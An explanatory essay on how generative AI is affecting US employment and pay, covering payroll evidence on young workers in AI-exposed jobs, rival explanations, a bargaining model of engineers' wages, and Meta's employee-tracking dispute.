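The main sample consists of firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any time. Using the same firms throughout avoids counting a new ADP client's staff as new hires, but it excludes recent start-ups and firms that closed. Large firms and manufacturers also make up a larger share of the sample than of the US economy. About 30 per cent of the records have no job title, so where possible the researchers used the same worker's title from another month.

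ADP's payroll records include each worker's age and job title but not whether the worker uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore rank occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI can do. Their main ranking comes from a 2024 study that scored the tasks in each occupation. Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half if the model would need extra software to do so.

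The economists divide the ranking into five groups with equal numbers of occupations. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and plumbers, cleaners and dishwashers are in the least exposed. The number of jobs differs greatly between groups. In a similar ADP sample described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the most exposed fifth of occupations held 38 per cent of the jobs and the least exposed fifth held 6 per cent.

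These scores describe what a model could do, whether or not firms use it that way. Chief executives are also in the most exposed group, although hardly any firm has put AI in that job. A second measure, based on Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, is closer to actual use. It separates conversations in which people hand over a whole task from those in which they work on it with the model or ask for an explanation.

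### Nineteen per cent below what?

The records show no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs.

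Suppose exposed jobs and other jobs each employed 100 young workers in November 2022. By June 2026, exposed jobs employed 89 and the others 110. Exposed jobs would have needed 110 young workers to keep pace, so they were 19 per cent short. Of that gap of 21, 11 came from the fall from 100 to 89, and 10 from not growing as the other jobs did. The gap could also be 19 per cent without any fall, if exposed jobs had stayed at 100 while the others grew to 123.

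Almost everyone who was between 22 and 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so the later 89 are nearly all different people from the original 100. The figure therefore doesn't mean that employers dismissed 11 of the original group. An age group like this constantly needs new recruits, and it shrinks within a few years if firms simply recruit less.

Firms seem to have recruited less. The share of young workers leaving their employers fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the difference in employment between them came from hiring. This can still be displacement, but the people affected never appear on the payroll they would have joined.

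The young workers' losses barely change the total because so few workers are that young. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7 per cent of the jobs in November 2022, and 57 per cent of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. For young workers in those groups, the 21 missing jobs in every 100 therefore come to less than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In a smaller sample going back to 2018, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The gap was 5 points for those aged 26 to 30. For every older group, the difference was about 3 points or less in either direction and could easily be due to chance.

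Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand over whole tasks. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where users mostly work with Claude, and experienced workers there did slightly better. Base pay hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but this figure excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

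The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 by the same measure, and it is still widening. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that "whatever it is, it's not going away."

### Young and older software developers

According to the October 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, employment has fallen a lot among software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen a little among the next-youngest groups, and grown among everyone older. The profession has therefore become harder to enter, though it is not disappearing from these payrolls as a whole.

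Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that employment among the youngest developers has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024. The dashboard measures its trends from November 2022, so they also include the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

The number of young developers fell by 20 per cent, from 100 to about 80 for example. This is much worse than the 19 per cent fall for all exposed occupations, which is measured relative to a comparison group. If that group grew from 100 to 110 over the same period, young developers would be about 27 per cent below its path.

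### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

A firm in trouble may stop hiring young people for every kind of job. If the number of young staff falls from 50 to 40 in its offices, where jobs are more exposed to AI, and from 50 to 40 in its warehouse, where they are less exposed, AI is an unlikely reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared more and less exposed jobs within each firm in each month. For this firm, the comparison would show no gap. If the warehouse had kept all 50, it would show a gap of 20 per cent.

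The study's main result used to be the within-firm gap, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put at 16 per cent in the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in many missing titles, and they now estimate the gap at about 7 per cent for the most exposed occupations and 10 per cent for the second most exposed. In samples limited to larger firms, the estimate for the most exposed occupations falls to 5 or 6 per cent, and the true gap could be zero.

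The headline gap rose from 16 to 19 per cent after the researchers switched to a simpler measure, so the two figures do not show that the gap grew. The new measure needs fewer modelling choices, but it cannot distinguish a firm that is replacing junior office staff from one that is shrinking altogether. The within-firm comparison excludes company-wide changes in hiring, so it misses any effect AI has by leading a software company to hire fewer people of every kind. The effect of AI could therefore be larger than 7 per cent, but the within-firm comparison is much weaker evidence of an AI effect than it was a year ago.

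### Interest rates, remote work and education

Employment growth for young workers in jobs exposed to AI may have lagged for reasons unrelated to AI. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, before and after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
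|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that young workers' employment began falling too early for AI to be the main cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. They attribute the fall in employment to "the sharpest monetary policy tightening cycle in four decades", according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

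The Stanford economists reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes their estimate, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make or build things. It may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies, which had relied on cheap money from investors.

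Iscenko and Curto Millet have a better case on timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepted that the decline within firms becomes clear only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. An AI effect starting in 2024 is more plausible anyway, since few companies could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within weeks of its release.

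Overhiring in technology cannot explain the general pattern. The shortfall is 19.3 points overall, 19.0 when the researchers leave out all computer occupations, and 16.6 when they leave out technology firms. This is a good defence of the claim about young office workers, but not of the claim about software engineers. Even if young accountants and receptionists are losing work because of AI, young developers could be losing it mostly because technology companies hired too many people in 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves say that the steep fall among young developers has several causes.

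Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. It may make employers less willing to hire juniors, who are harder to train from a distance, and software developers often work remotely. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work could explain why juniors made up a smaller share of people hired into AI-exposed jobs. In the payroll data, remote work explains little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the data or from how each team defines a junior.

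Education is the only adjustment in the table that makes a large difference by itself. It reduces the shortfall by half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other, where the remaining shortfall could be due to chance. Something else may have gone wrong for educated young people, such as missed schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn from books and lectures, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range, from about 9 to 18 points in their preferred sample. The data aren't sufficient to determine where in that range the true figure lies, because no occupation in the least exposed group has a large share of graduates to compare with.

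### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, when people could do them from home. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain by late 2022, and the remaining 17 took young workers' relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

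The researchers argue that if the whole decline were an aftereffect of the pandemic, it would have stopped once employment returned to normal. The argument is reasonable, but a labour market can overshoot. Companies that hired too many graduates in 2021 may recruit unusually few for several years, until enough of the earlier recruits have left. If so, the gap should narrow even as AI improves, though it was still widening in 2026.

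### A weaker pattern in national data

The ADP sample may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed occupations was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's shortfall could have been zero. Almost all of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many software engineers work, the shortfalls are nearly the same, at 23 points in ADP and 21 in the survey.

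Meng and Chen checked the pattern in two other government sources. They measured how young workers' employment in exposed jobs changed relative to other jobs, then compared this with the change for older workers. By this comparison, young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell about 16 per cent in employers' records up to the end of 2025. It fell about 12 per cent up to September 2026 in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. The survey estimate was only 2 per cent, which could be due to chance, when the researchers gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

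They also found that young workers in the same exposed industries lost about 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and 18 per cent around that of 2008–2009, when no company could have replaced them with a language model. Weak hiring hurts people looking for a first job. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) offers the same explanation for the present. Firms are hiring and dismissing few people, so existing employees keep their jobs while newcomers wait for openings.

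In both earlier downturns, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers too, but this time it seems to have held steady or grown slightly. Ordinary caution about hiring can explain why a firm takes on no juniors, but it less easily explains why employment in exposed jobs keeps growing for people in their forties. AI that does a beginner's tasks but still needs an experienced person to check its work would explain both, and so would remote work.

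### Graduate unemployment and job postings

If fewer young people are getting office jobs, more graduates might be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such an increase in the Current Population Survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. They focused on June, July and August, when a new class starts looking for work and unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

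Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu thought this might be the first summer in which companies used AI widely enough for an effect to show. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching for one, the rate was nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

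The unemployment rate does not measure which jobs people get. Suppose 40 of every 100 graduates used to find work in occupations exposed to AI, and only 32 do now. If the other 8 become teaching assistants or sell cars, the unemployment rate does not change, though they may earn and learn less than they had hoped. Comparing graduates with young people without degrees could also hide a problem that both groups share. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* notes that employment rates for young adults have lagged at every level of education. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore strong evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates, but much weaker evidence that young engineers are finding engineering jobs.

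Demand for software developers has meanwhile begun to recover. US advertisements for software jobs rose by almost 15 per cent from late February 2025 to autumn 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7 per cent, according to figures from the job site Indeed that Tech Times UK cited via CNBC. Software advertisements were still about 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, so they must have been about 37 per cent below it when the recovery began.

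Senior positions accounted for 71 per cent of the growth in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Less senior positions accounted for the rest, so postings for them grew too. More postings do not necessarily mean more hiring, because AI has made advertisements easy to write and employers may now post more jobs that they have little intention of filling.

These results are more compatible than the headlines about them suggest. A region might have 1,000 developers, 100 of them aged 22 to 25, and a few years later have 80 young developers and 940 older ones. Payroll records would show a 20 per cent fall in the number of young developers and a 2 per cent rise in the total. Most new job advertisements would be for experienced people. If the 20 young people who would have become developers found other work, the unemployment rate would not change.

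### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

Exposure scores cannot show whether the firms that hire fewer juniors are the ones using AI. Several studies have compared firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, and their results conflict.

Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements to compare US firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply in the adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Advertisements for junior jobs also listed fewer tasks that AI can do, as one would expect if firms were giving those tasks to AI.

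In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard studied Denmark, where the authorities keep detailed records on workers and employers. They found the same difference between young and older workers as in the United States. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the difference was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If young workers fall behind equally in firms that promote AI and in firms that don't, the simpler explanation is something other than those firms' own use of AI.

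Both results could be correct. Danish firms may mostly have encouraged people to use a chatbot, which is a much smaller step than rebuilding a department around AI. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the Danish paper, quotes Humlum as saying that "two years in", the changes in how people work had not affected their pay. Two years after ChatGPT's release, AI agents could do far less of a junior developer's job than they can now.

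A firm may also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work later, as Airbnb's chief executive said he had seen other companies do. The Danish method would classify that firm as not encouraging AI, so its drop in junior hiring would look like evidence against an effect of AI.

The American result, by contrast, may overstate AI's effect because firms choose when to adopt it. A company that wants to save money may adopt AI and freeze junior hiring in the same month, without the adoption causing the freeze. If the company were simply doing badly, senior employment would probably have fallen too, but a hiring freeze spares existing employees.

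Software engineering may not follow the general pattern. Meng and Chen cite a study in which firms that adopted GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. That finding may not apply to agents, because Copilot helps a person write code, whereas an agent can complete the small repairs that teams used to give to beginners. The most useful new evidence would be junior hiring at software firms before and after they introduced agents, compared with similar firms that introduced them later.

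### Managers and older staff

In theory, many managers are as exposed to AI as the people they supervise. Managers of computer departments are in the most exposed group, along with software developers. Sales, marketing, finance and operations managers are in the second most exposed group, as are supervisors of office staff.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. If AI were removing middle managers in large numbers, employment in this age group should have fallen, since few managers are in their early twenties.

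This is only indirect evidence about managers. The group also includes people who supervise nobody, such as a 42-year-old accountant, so growth in senior specialists could hide a fall in managers. A 42-year-old manager whom Amazon has made an individual contributor also stays on the payroll and in the same group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish results by occupation every month, so someone could fairly easily compare managers of computer departments with software developers directly.

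Some evidence suggests that managers' skills protect them. The researchers scored occupations by how much they depend on textbook knowledge and how much they depend on knowledge from practice, such as how to coach others and resolve conflicts. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend more on knowledge from practice, even after adjusting for education. Coaching and resolving conflicts are also the tasks that Block's plan to replace its middle managers left to people or did not clearly assign.

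But age could protect managers simply because firms find it easier not to hire a graduate than to dismiss someone who has been there for fifteen years, knows the customers and is owed severance pay. If that is why older staff have kept their jobs, they will be safe only until their company decides to reorganise. Payroll records such as ADP's would then show departures rising among people in their forties, which had not happened by June 2026.

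### Where the next managers would come from

Meng and Chen note that firms use entry-level jobs to teach new hires how the firm works, find out who is good and build a pool of people to promote. A company that hires fewer juniors today will therefore have fewer people to choose from when it needs managers in the 2030s.

Suppose a software company recruits 100 juniors a year, 40 of them are still there after ten years, and 8 of those 40 become managers. If it recruits 81 instead, about 32 will remain, and promoting the same share will give it 6 or 7 managers a year. It can still fill all 8 posts by promoting one in four instead of one in five, but it will then have to accept some people it would previously have passed over.

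There may be no shortage if the company needs fewer managers by then. If each manager supervised 10 people instead of 8, the company would need a fifth fewer managers for the same staff, about the same as the fall in recruitment. The danger is greater for a company that stops hiring juniors because of what AI can do now and wrongly assumes that AI will also be able to manage people in ten years.

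Such a company could hire experienced engineers from its competitors, but only while some competitors still train them. Training a junior costs money for years, and a rival that hasn't spent that money can offer the trained engineer a higher salary. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the training to others. AI makes this old problem worse, because juniors used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing simple work that an agent can now do more cheaply.

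Nobody has yet measured the effect on the supply of managers, and it is too early to do so, because someone who failed to find a first job at 22 in 2023 is only 25 now. As the missing juniors get older, however, researchers can use workers' ages to distinguish a past shortage of junior hiring from job losses among experienced workers. The oldest people in the first affected group were 25 in 2023 and are about 28 now, so a gap among workers in their late twenties may only reflect jobs they didn't get a few years ago. A gap among workers aged 31 to 34 could not have arisen that way. The estimates for that group are between 1 and 3 points, small enough to be chance. If the gap widens before about 2029, when the first of the missing juniors turn 31, AI or something else will have begun to displace experienced workers.

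## Who gains bargaining power when AI can do part of the job

Engineers who keep their jobs still have to agree with their employer on pay, and AI can change the result even if nobody leaves. It does this by shifting bargaining power, the ability to obtain a larger share of the value that a firm and a worker create together. Economists often use this rule for one person's pay, w:

w = O + b(V − F − O)

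V is the value the firm produces in a year with a particular engineer, and F is what it would keep if the engineer left. O is the engineer's outside option, which is what they would earn after leaving, usually at another company. The firm and the engineer together are better off by V − F − O if the engineer stays, and the engineer's pay is O plus a share b of that surplus. The table assumes an equal split (b = 0.5) and gives all amounts in thousands of dollars a year.

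| Situation | V | F | O | Engineer's pay | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 300 | 0 | 150 | 225 | 75 |
| AI can do part of the job without the engineer | 300 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 125 |
| The engineer also produces more with AI | 400 | 100 | 150 | 225 | 175 |
| Other employers then lower their offers | 400 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

At first, only this engineer understands the firm's billing software, so the firm would lose the whole 300 if the engineer left. The firm then buys agents that can fix routine faults in that software even without the engineer. The engineer does the same work as before, but pay falls by 50 because a resignation would now cost the firm only 200. In the third row, the engineer uses the agents to build features that nobody had time for, which restores the original salary. In the last row, other companies have cut back on hiring, and the engineer's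 best outside offer drops to 100.

With an equal split, the rule simplifies to w = (V − F + O) / 2. AI that raises V and F by the same amount therefore leaves pay unchanged, however productive the engineer becomes. Trials of coding tools help estimate V but not F, so they are a poor guide to pay.

Pay can rise even when AI takes over a large part of a job. The Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over* describes estimates by the economists Freund and Mann that if AI did all the processing and analysing of records, average pay would rise in occupations that do a lot of this work. People would spend the time saved on other tasks, such as dealing with customers. This depends on those tasks being worth doing for more hours a week.

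The engineer earns 225 in both the first and the third row, which is 75 per cent of the value produced in the first and 56 per cent in the third. Labour's share of output can therefore fall without pay falling. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages. But they assume a competitive economy, which leaves out the bargaining power that the rule describes.

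### Juniors, managers, owners and AI suppliers

Suppose a junior engineer produces 150 and could earn 80 elsewhere. Without AI, pay is 115. If agents can do enough of the junior's work to raise F, what the firm would make without the junior, to 80, hiring the junior adds only 70, less than the junior could earn elsewhere. No salary would suit both sides, so the firm doesn't hire. Juniors can therefore lose work even if pay doesn't fall for those who remain.

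Senior engineers are in a better position as long as agents need someone to direct them and catch their mistakes, because AI then raises V more than F. But much of their value may come from knowing one company's systems, which other employers won't pay for, so AI can make them more valuable to their firm without getting them better offers elsewhere.

A system like Block's world model raises F for a middle manager, because information would keep moving after the manager left. The manager's outside option is also weak when many companies are removing managers at once, and knowledge of whom to ask at Amazon is worth little at Block. The managers who stay may still gain bargaining power, since a firm loses more when someone with 15 direct reports leaves than when someone with 8 does.

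Executives help decide which AI the firm buys, what the AI may do and who sees its reports. The simple rule leaves out this advantage, which executives can use to make their subordinates easier to replace while leaving their own work unchanged.

Owners receive what is left after the engineer's pay. This amount rises from 75 to 200 in the table, but they still have to pay for the AI. If the supplier raises its price by 30, and the firm would use the same agents with or without the engineer, V and F both fall by 30, so the engineer's pay stays the same and the owners bear the whole increase. How much a supplier can charge depends mainly on how easily the firm can switch to a rival. A company that can change models in an afternoon is in a stronger position than one whose records, instructions and permissions all sit inside a single vendor's product.

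### Recorded work, monitoring and small teams

AI can also change pay by giving the employer access to what an employee knows. An engineer who has spent ten years fixing the same software knows many things that aren't in any manual. If the firm records how the engineer works and trains an agent on the recordings, F rises. The engineer still has the knowledge, so other employers' offers don't fall immediately. They may fall later if the supplier puts the same knowledge into a model that every firm can buy.

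Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, analyse bargaining power using the example of a café in a chain. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people on the spot should make decisions because they cannot pass everything they know to a central planner. A manager who knows what the neighbourhood likes and owns the café could carry on alone if talks with the chain failed. If AI turns that knowledge into data and the chain owns both the data and the café, the manager has nothing to fall back on.

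In the model, a manager's reward for extra effort is a third of what it adds when everyone works together, plus a sixth of what it adds when only the manager and headquarters do, plus half of what it adds when the manager works alone. Suppose the effort would add $60,000 a year in each case. An owner-manager would receive all $60,000, while a manager who owns neither the café nor the knowledge would receive $30,000. The second manager has much less reason to learn about the neighbourhood. A software company that records every useful trick could have the same problem, because its engineers would gain less from finding new ones.

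Monitoring software can also lower pay by making slacking easier to detect. Firms that can't easily see who is working hard may pay more than employees' best alternative so that they have something to lose. Suppose slacking is worth $10,000 a year to an employee, and the firm has a one-in-five chance of noticing and dismissing them. The job must then pay at least $50,000 more than the alternative, since a fifth of $50,000 is $10,000. If software raises the chance of detection to one in two, $20,000 is enough. For an employee whose best alternative pays $150,000, the necessary salary drops from $200,000 to $170,000. The firm may also need fewer supervisors.

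This works only if the software measures the right thing. Keystrokes are a bad measure of an engineer's effort, because someone thinking hard about a design may type nothing all morning. A firm that relies on them could pay engineers less and get more typing without getting more effort.

Working in a small team can raise an engineer's pay, because the engineer is harder to replace. If one of four engineers leaves, there may be nobody left who understands the billing system, whereas a team of 40 can usually cover the loss. The median start-up at the seed stage, the first main round of outside investment, now has four employees, according to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*. Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, argues that smaller teams leave more money for each person. The median first grant of shares to individual contributors rose by nearly 11 per cent over two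 years, and their median salary rose by 6.4 per cent.

The salary increase of about 3 per cent a year is unremarkable. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that base pay for all US private-sector workers rose by 3.3 per cent in the year to November 2026. Employees of small start-ups have therefore gained mainly in shares, which may prove worthless. Good records also weaken this kind of bargaining power, because a replacement who can ask an AI system how the billing software works may need days instead of months to take over.

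### Pay by seniority and skill

Pay has held up well in the industries where AI can do the most. Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compares employment and average weekly wages since the autumn of 2022 in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*.

| Sector | Employment | Average weekly wage |
|---|---|---|
| All US sectors | +2.5% | +7.5% |
| The tenth of sectors most exposed to AI | −1% | +8.5% |
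| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% |

The wage growth in the last row could reflect a gain in software engineers' bargaining power, or a fall in the share of engineers who are low-paid, which also raises the average. Pave's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* reports that entry-level staff fell from 22.9 to 16.7 per cent of software engineers at the companies in its data between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while senior individual contributors rose from 9.1 to 11.6 per cent. If entry-level engineers earn $130,000, senior ones $300,000 and everyone else $200,000, this shift raises the average by 3.5 per cent even if nobody gets a raise. That would explain more than a third of the 9 points by which wage growth in computer systems design exceeded the national average.

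Davis also looked at 205 occupations and found no overall link between AI exposure and wage growth. But the relationship varied with the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners in the same occupation. In occupations with no premium, a standard increase in exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. In occupations with very high premiums, it was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. Davis suggests that AI replaces book learning but complements experience.

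The explanation is plausible, but his data have the same weakness. Hiring fewer beginners would produce a similar pattern even if nobody got a raise, because an occupation's average wage rises most from losing beginners where they earn much less than everyone else. Data that followed the same people over time would show whether experienced workers are getting larger raises.

Premiums for AI skills also grow with seniority. AlgeriaTech's *The AI Premium Is Real* cites figures from the pay website Levels.fyi for the third quarter of 2025. Entry-level AI engineers earned about 6 per cent more than other engineers at their level, down from 11 per cent in 2024. For staff engineers, who are very senior individual contributors, the premium rose from 16 to 19 per cent. TechNode Global reports a premium of 13 to 25 per cent in data from NodeFlair, a career platform in Singapore. It also reports that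 pay for senior, lead and managerial positions rose by at least 10.8 per cent.

People with AI skills may have been better engineers to begin with, so these premiums don't show how much a course in AI would raise an engineer's pay. The premiums also partly reflect demand for people who build AI systems rather than use them. The raises for managers are more surprising if AI is making them easier to replace. Companies may have kept the managers they most want and given them more to do, which would raise average pay even as the number of managers fell.

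Outside options have meanwhile weakened for workers in general. ADP Research found that people who changed jobs had pay gains of 6.6 per cent in December 2025, compared with 4.4 per cent for those who stayed. Five years earlier the figures were 5.7 and 3 per cent, so the advantage of moving shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 2.2. Richardson reports in *What happened to labor market dynamism?* that by February 2026 the advantage was at its lowest since ADP's data began in 2017. Turnover in January was also the lowest in nine years.

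Richardson, ADP's chief economist, attributes this to employers who became cautious about both hiring and firing after the pandemic. It can matter in a pay negotiation even if AI didn't cause it. An engineer who makes twice as much software with AI still has little bargaining power if nobody else is hiring.

Even experienced engineers may have less bargaining power because there are fewer jobs to move to. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Iscenko and Curto Millet showing that, in occupations highly exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel after peaking in spring 2022. The recent recovery in software advertisements has favoured senior positions, so experienced engineers may be the first to regain some bargaining power.

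### Why jobs have changed more than base pay

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, find that the change for young workers has so far shown up mainly in employment rather than pay. Pay should also fall if AI weakens their bargaining power, but firms rarely cut anyone's pay, which is the most likely reason for the difference.

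In the second row of the first table, AI has raised F to 100 and the rule gives a salary of 175. Suppose the firm won't cut the salary below the original 225. It then keeps 75 if the engineer stays and 100 if the engineer leaves, so it dismisses the engineer, who takes a job elsewhere for 150. Both would have done better if the firm had cut the salary to 175, which would have left it with 125.

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) argues that automation in the United States reduced workers' rents on a large scale between 1980 and 2016, before the current AI tools. A rent here is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Firms have the most to gain from automating jobs with high rents, because replacing those workers also saves the rent. Automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid on average about 35 per cent more than their alternatives.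 The lost rents made up a fifth of the relative fall in wages among the groups most exposed to automation.

They also estimate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but that firms' focus on automating high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the gain. In the example, this happens because the firm gains 25 by cutting its costs but the engineer it replaces loses 75, which leaves the two together worse off by 50.

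Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the rents as fixed, and acknowledge that the waste would not occur if workers and firms could freely renegotiate. The pattern they found also doesn't quite match AI's effects so far. Wage losses were largest among the better-paid members of each affected group, between the 70th and 95th percentiles, while AI seems to have hurt mainly people looking for a first job. If AI later follows the older pattern, well-paid engineers at large technology companies would be more exposed than recent payroll records suggest.

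Pay is rigid for people who stay in the same job. *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments*, which uses records from the largest US payroll company, found that only 2 per cent of these workers had their base pay cut in a given year. A firm can freeze pay and let inflation reduce its value, but this is slow. At 3 per cent inflation, frozen pay of 225 would take more than eight years to fall to the equivalent of 175.

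Recruiting fewer people is much quicker. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* gives the best evidence so far that companies do this when they adopt AI. It covers 5,414 firms that stored their code with GitHub before GitHub launched Copilot for companies in January 2023. Each firm had regular contract reviews on a schedule set before Copilot existed, and a review was a convenient time to buy it. The study compares firms with earlier and later reviews, which avoids the problem that growing firms are more eager to adopt AI.

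Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring was 29 per cent lower a year later for technical staff and about 40 per cent lower for junior software engineers, while departures did not rise. Meng and Chen cited a finding that firms with Copilot hired more entry-level engineers. The new study contradicts that finding and has the stronger design. One of its two authors works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and would presumably have preferred a different result. The data end in June 2025, so we can learn little from them about agents.

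The study also found that firms hired about 13 per cent fewer experienced software engineers from outside but filled as many of these jobs internally as before. This is good for engineers who want a promotion, but it makes it harder to get a rival offer to use in bargaining with their employer.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses and share grants. A company can cut these without changing anyone's salary, so a loss of bargaining power might appear there first. The workforce as a whole shows no sign of this, since gross pay rose by 4.8 per cent in the year to November 2026, faster than base pay. But that figure covers all kinds of private-sector workers, and longer hours could explain some of the difference.

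Employers can also lower pay without a formal pay cut by dismissing people and hiring them back. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that, according to the research firm Forrester, 55 per cent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of those layoffs by hiring workers abroad or at lower wages. The prediction about wages is believable, because people who have been out of work for months have poor alternatives if they refuse an offer. The prediction about workers abroad has less support. The Copilot study found no shift in hiring towards India, where hiring may even have slowed more than at headquarters.

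### Disputes at Meta and Microsoft

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional pictures of their screens (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta wanted to use the recordings to teach AI agents how people use computers. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in a memo that he expected agents to "primarily do the work" one day, with people directing and checking them (quoted in Platformer, *The week that Meta employees became training data*).

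In May, Meta employees put up flyers in several US offices calling the tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to The Next Web (2026). On the flyers, they cited the US law that protects workers who organise and asked colleagues to sign a petition. More than 1,500 did, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. They objected to the loss of privacy and to having too little control over when the software recorded them. They also complained that it drained their laptop batteries and used up their home internet.

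Meta partly gave in by letting employees pause the recording and giving some a way to opt out, but IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* reports that the programme continued. Meta suspended it only after an internal data leak, pending an investigation, according to *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

The employees had some leverage because Meta's executives considered them the best people for the AI to learn from, but each had very little alone. If one employee out of tens of thousands opts out, the agents learn almost as much as before, so F is nearly equal to V. Only a refusal by a large group would have hurt Meta much, and the people who signed made up about 2 per cent of its workforce. The concessions also covered only the recordings. Meta cut 8,000 jobs, a tenth of the total, in the same month the flyers appeared.

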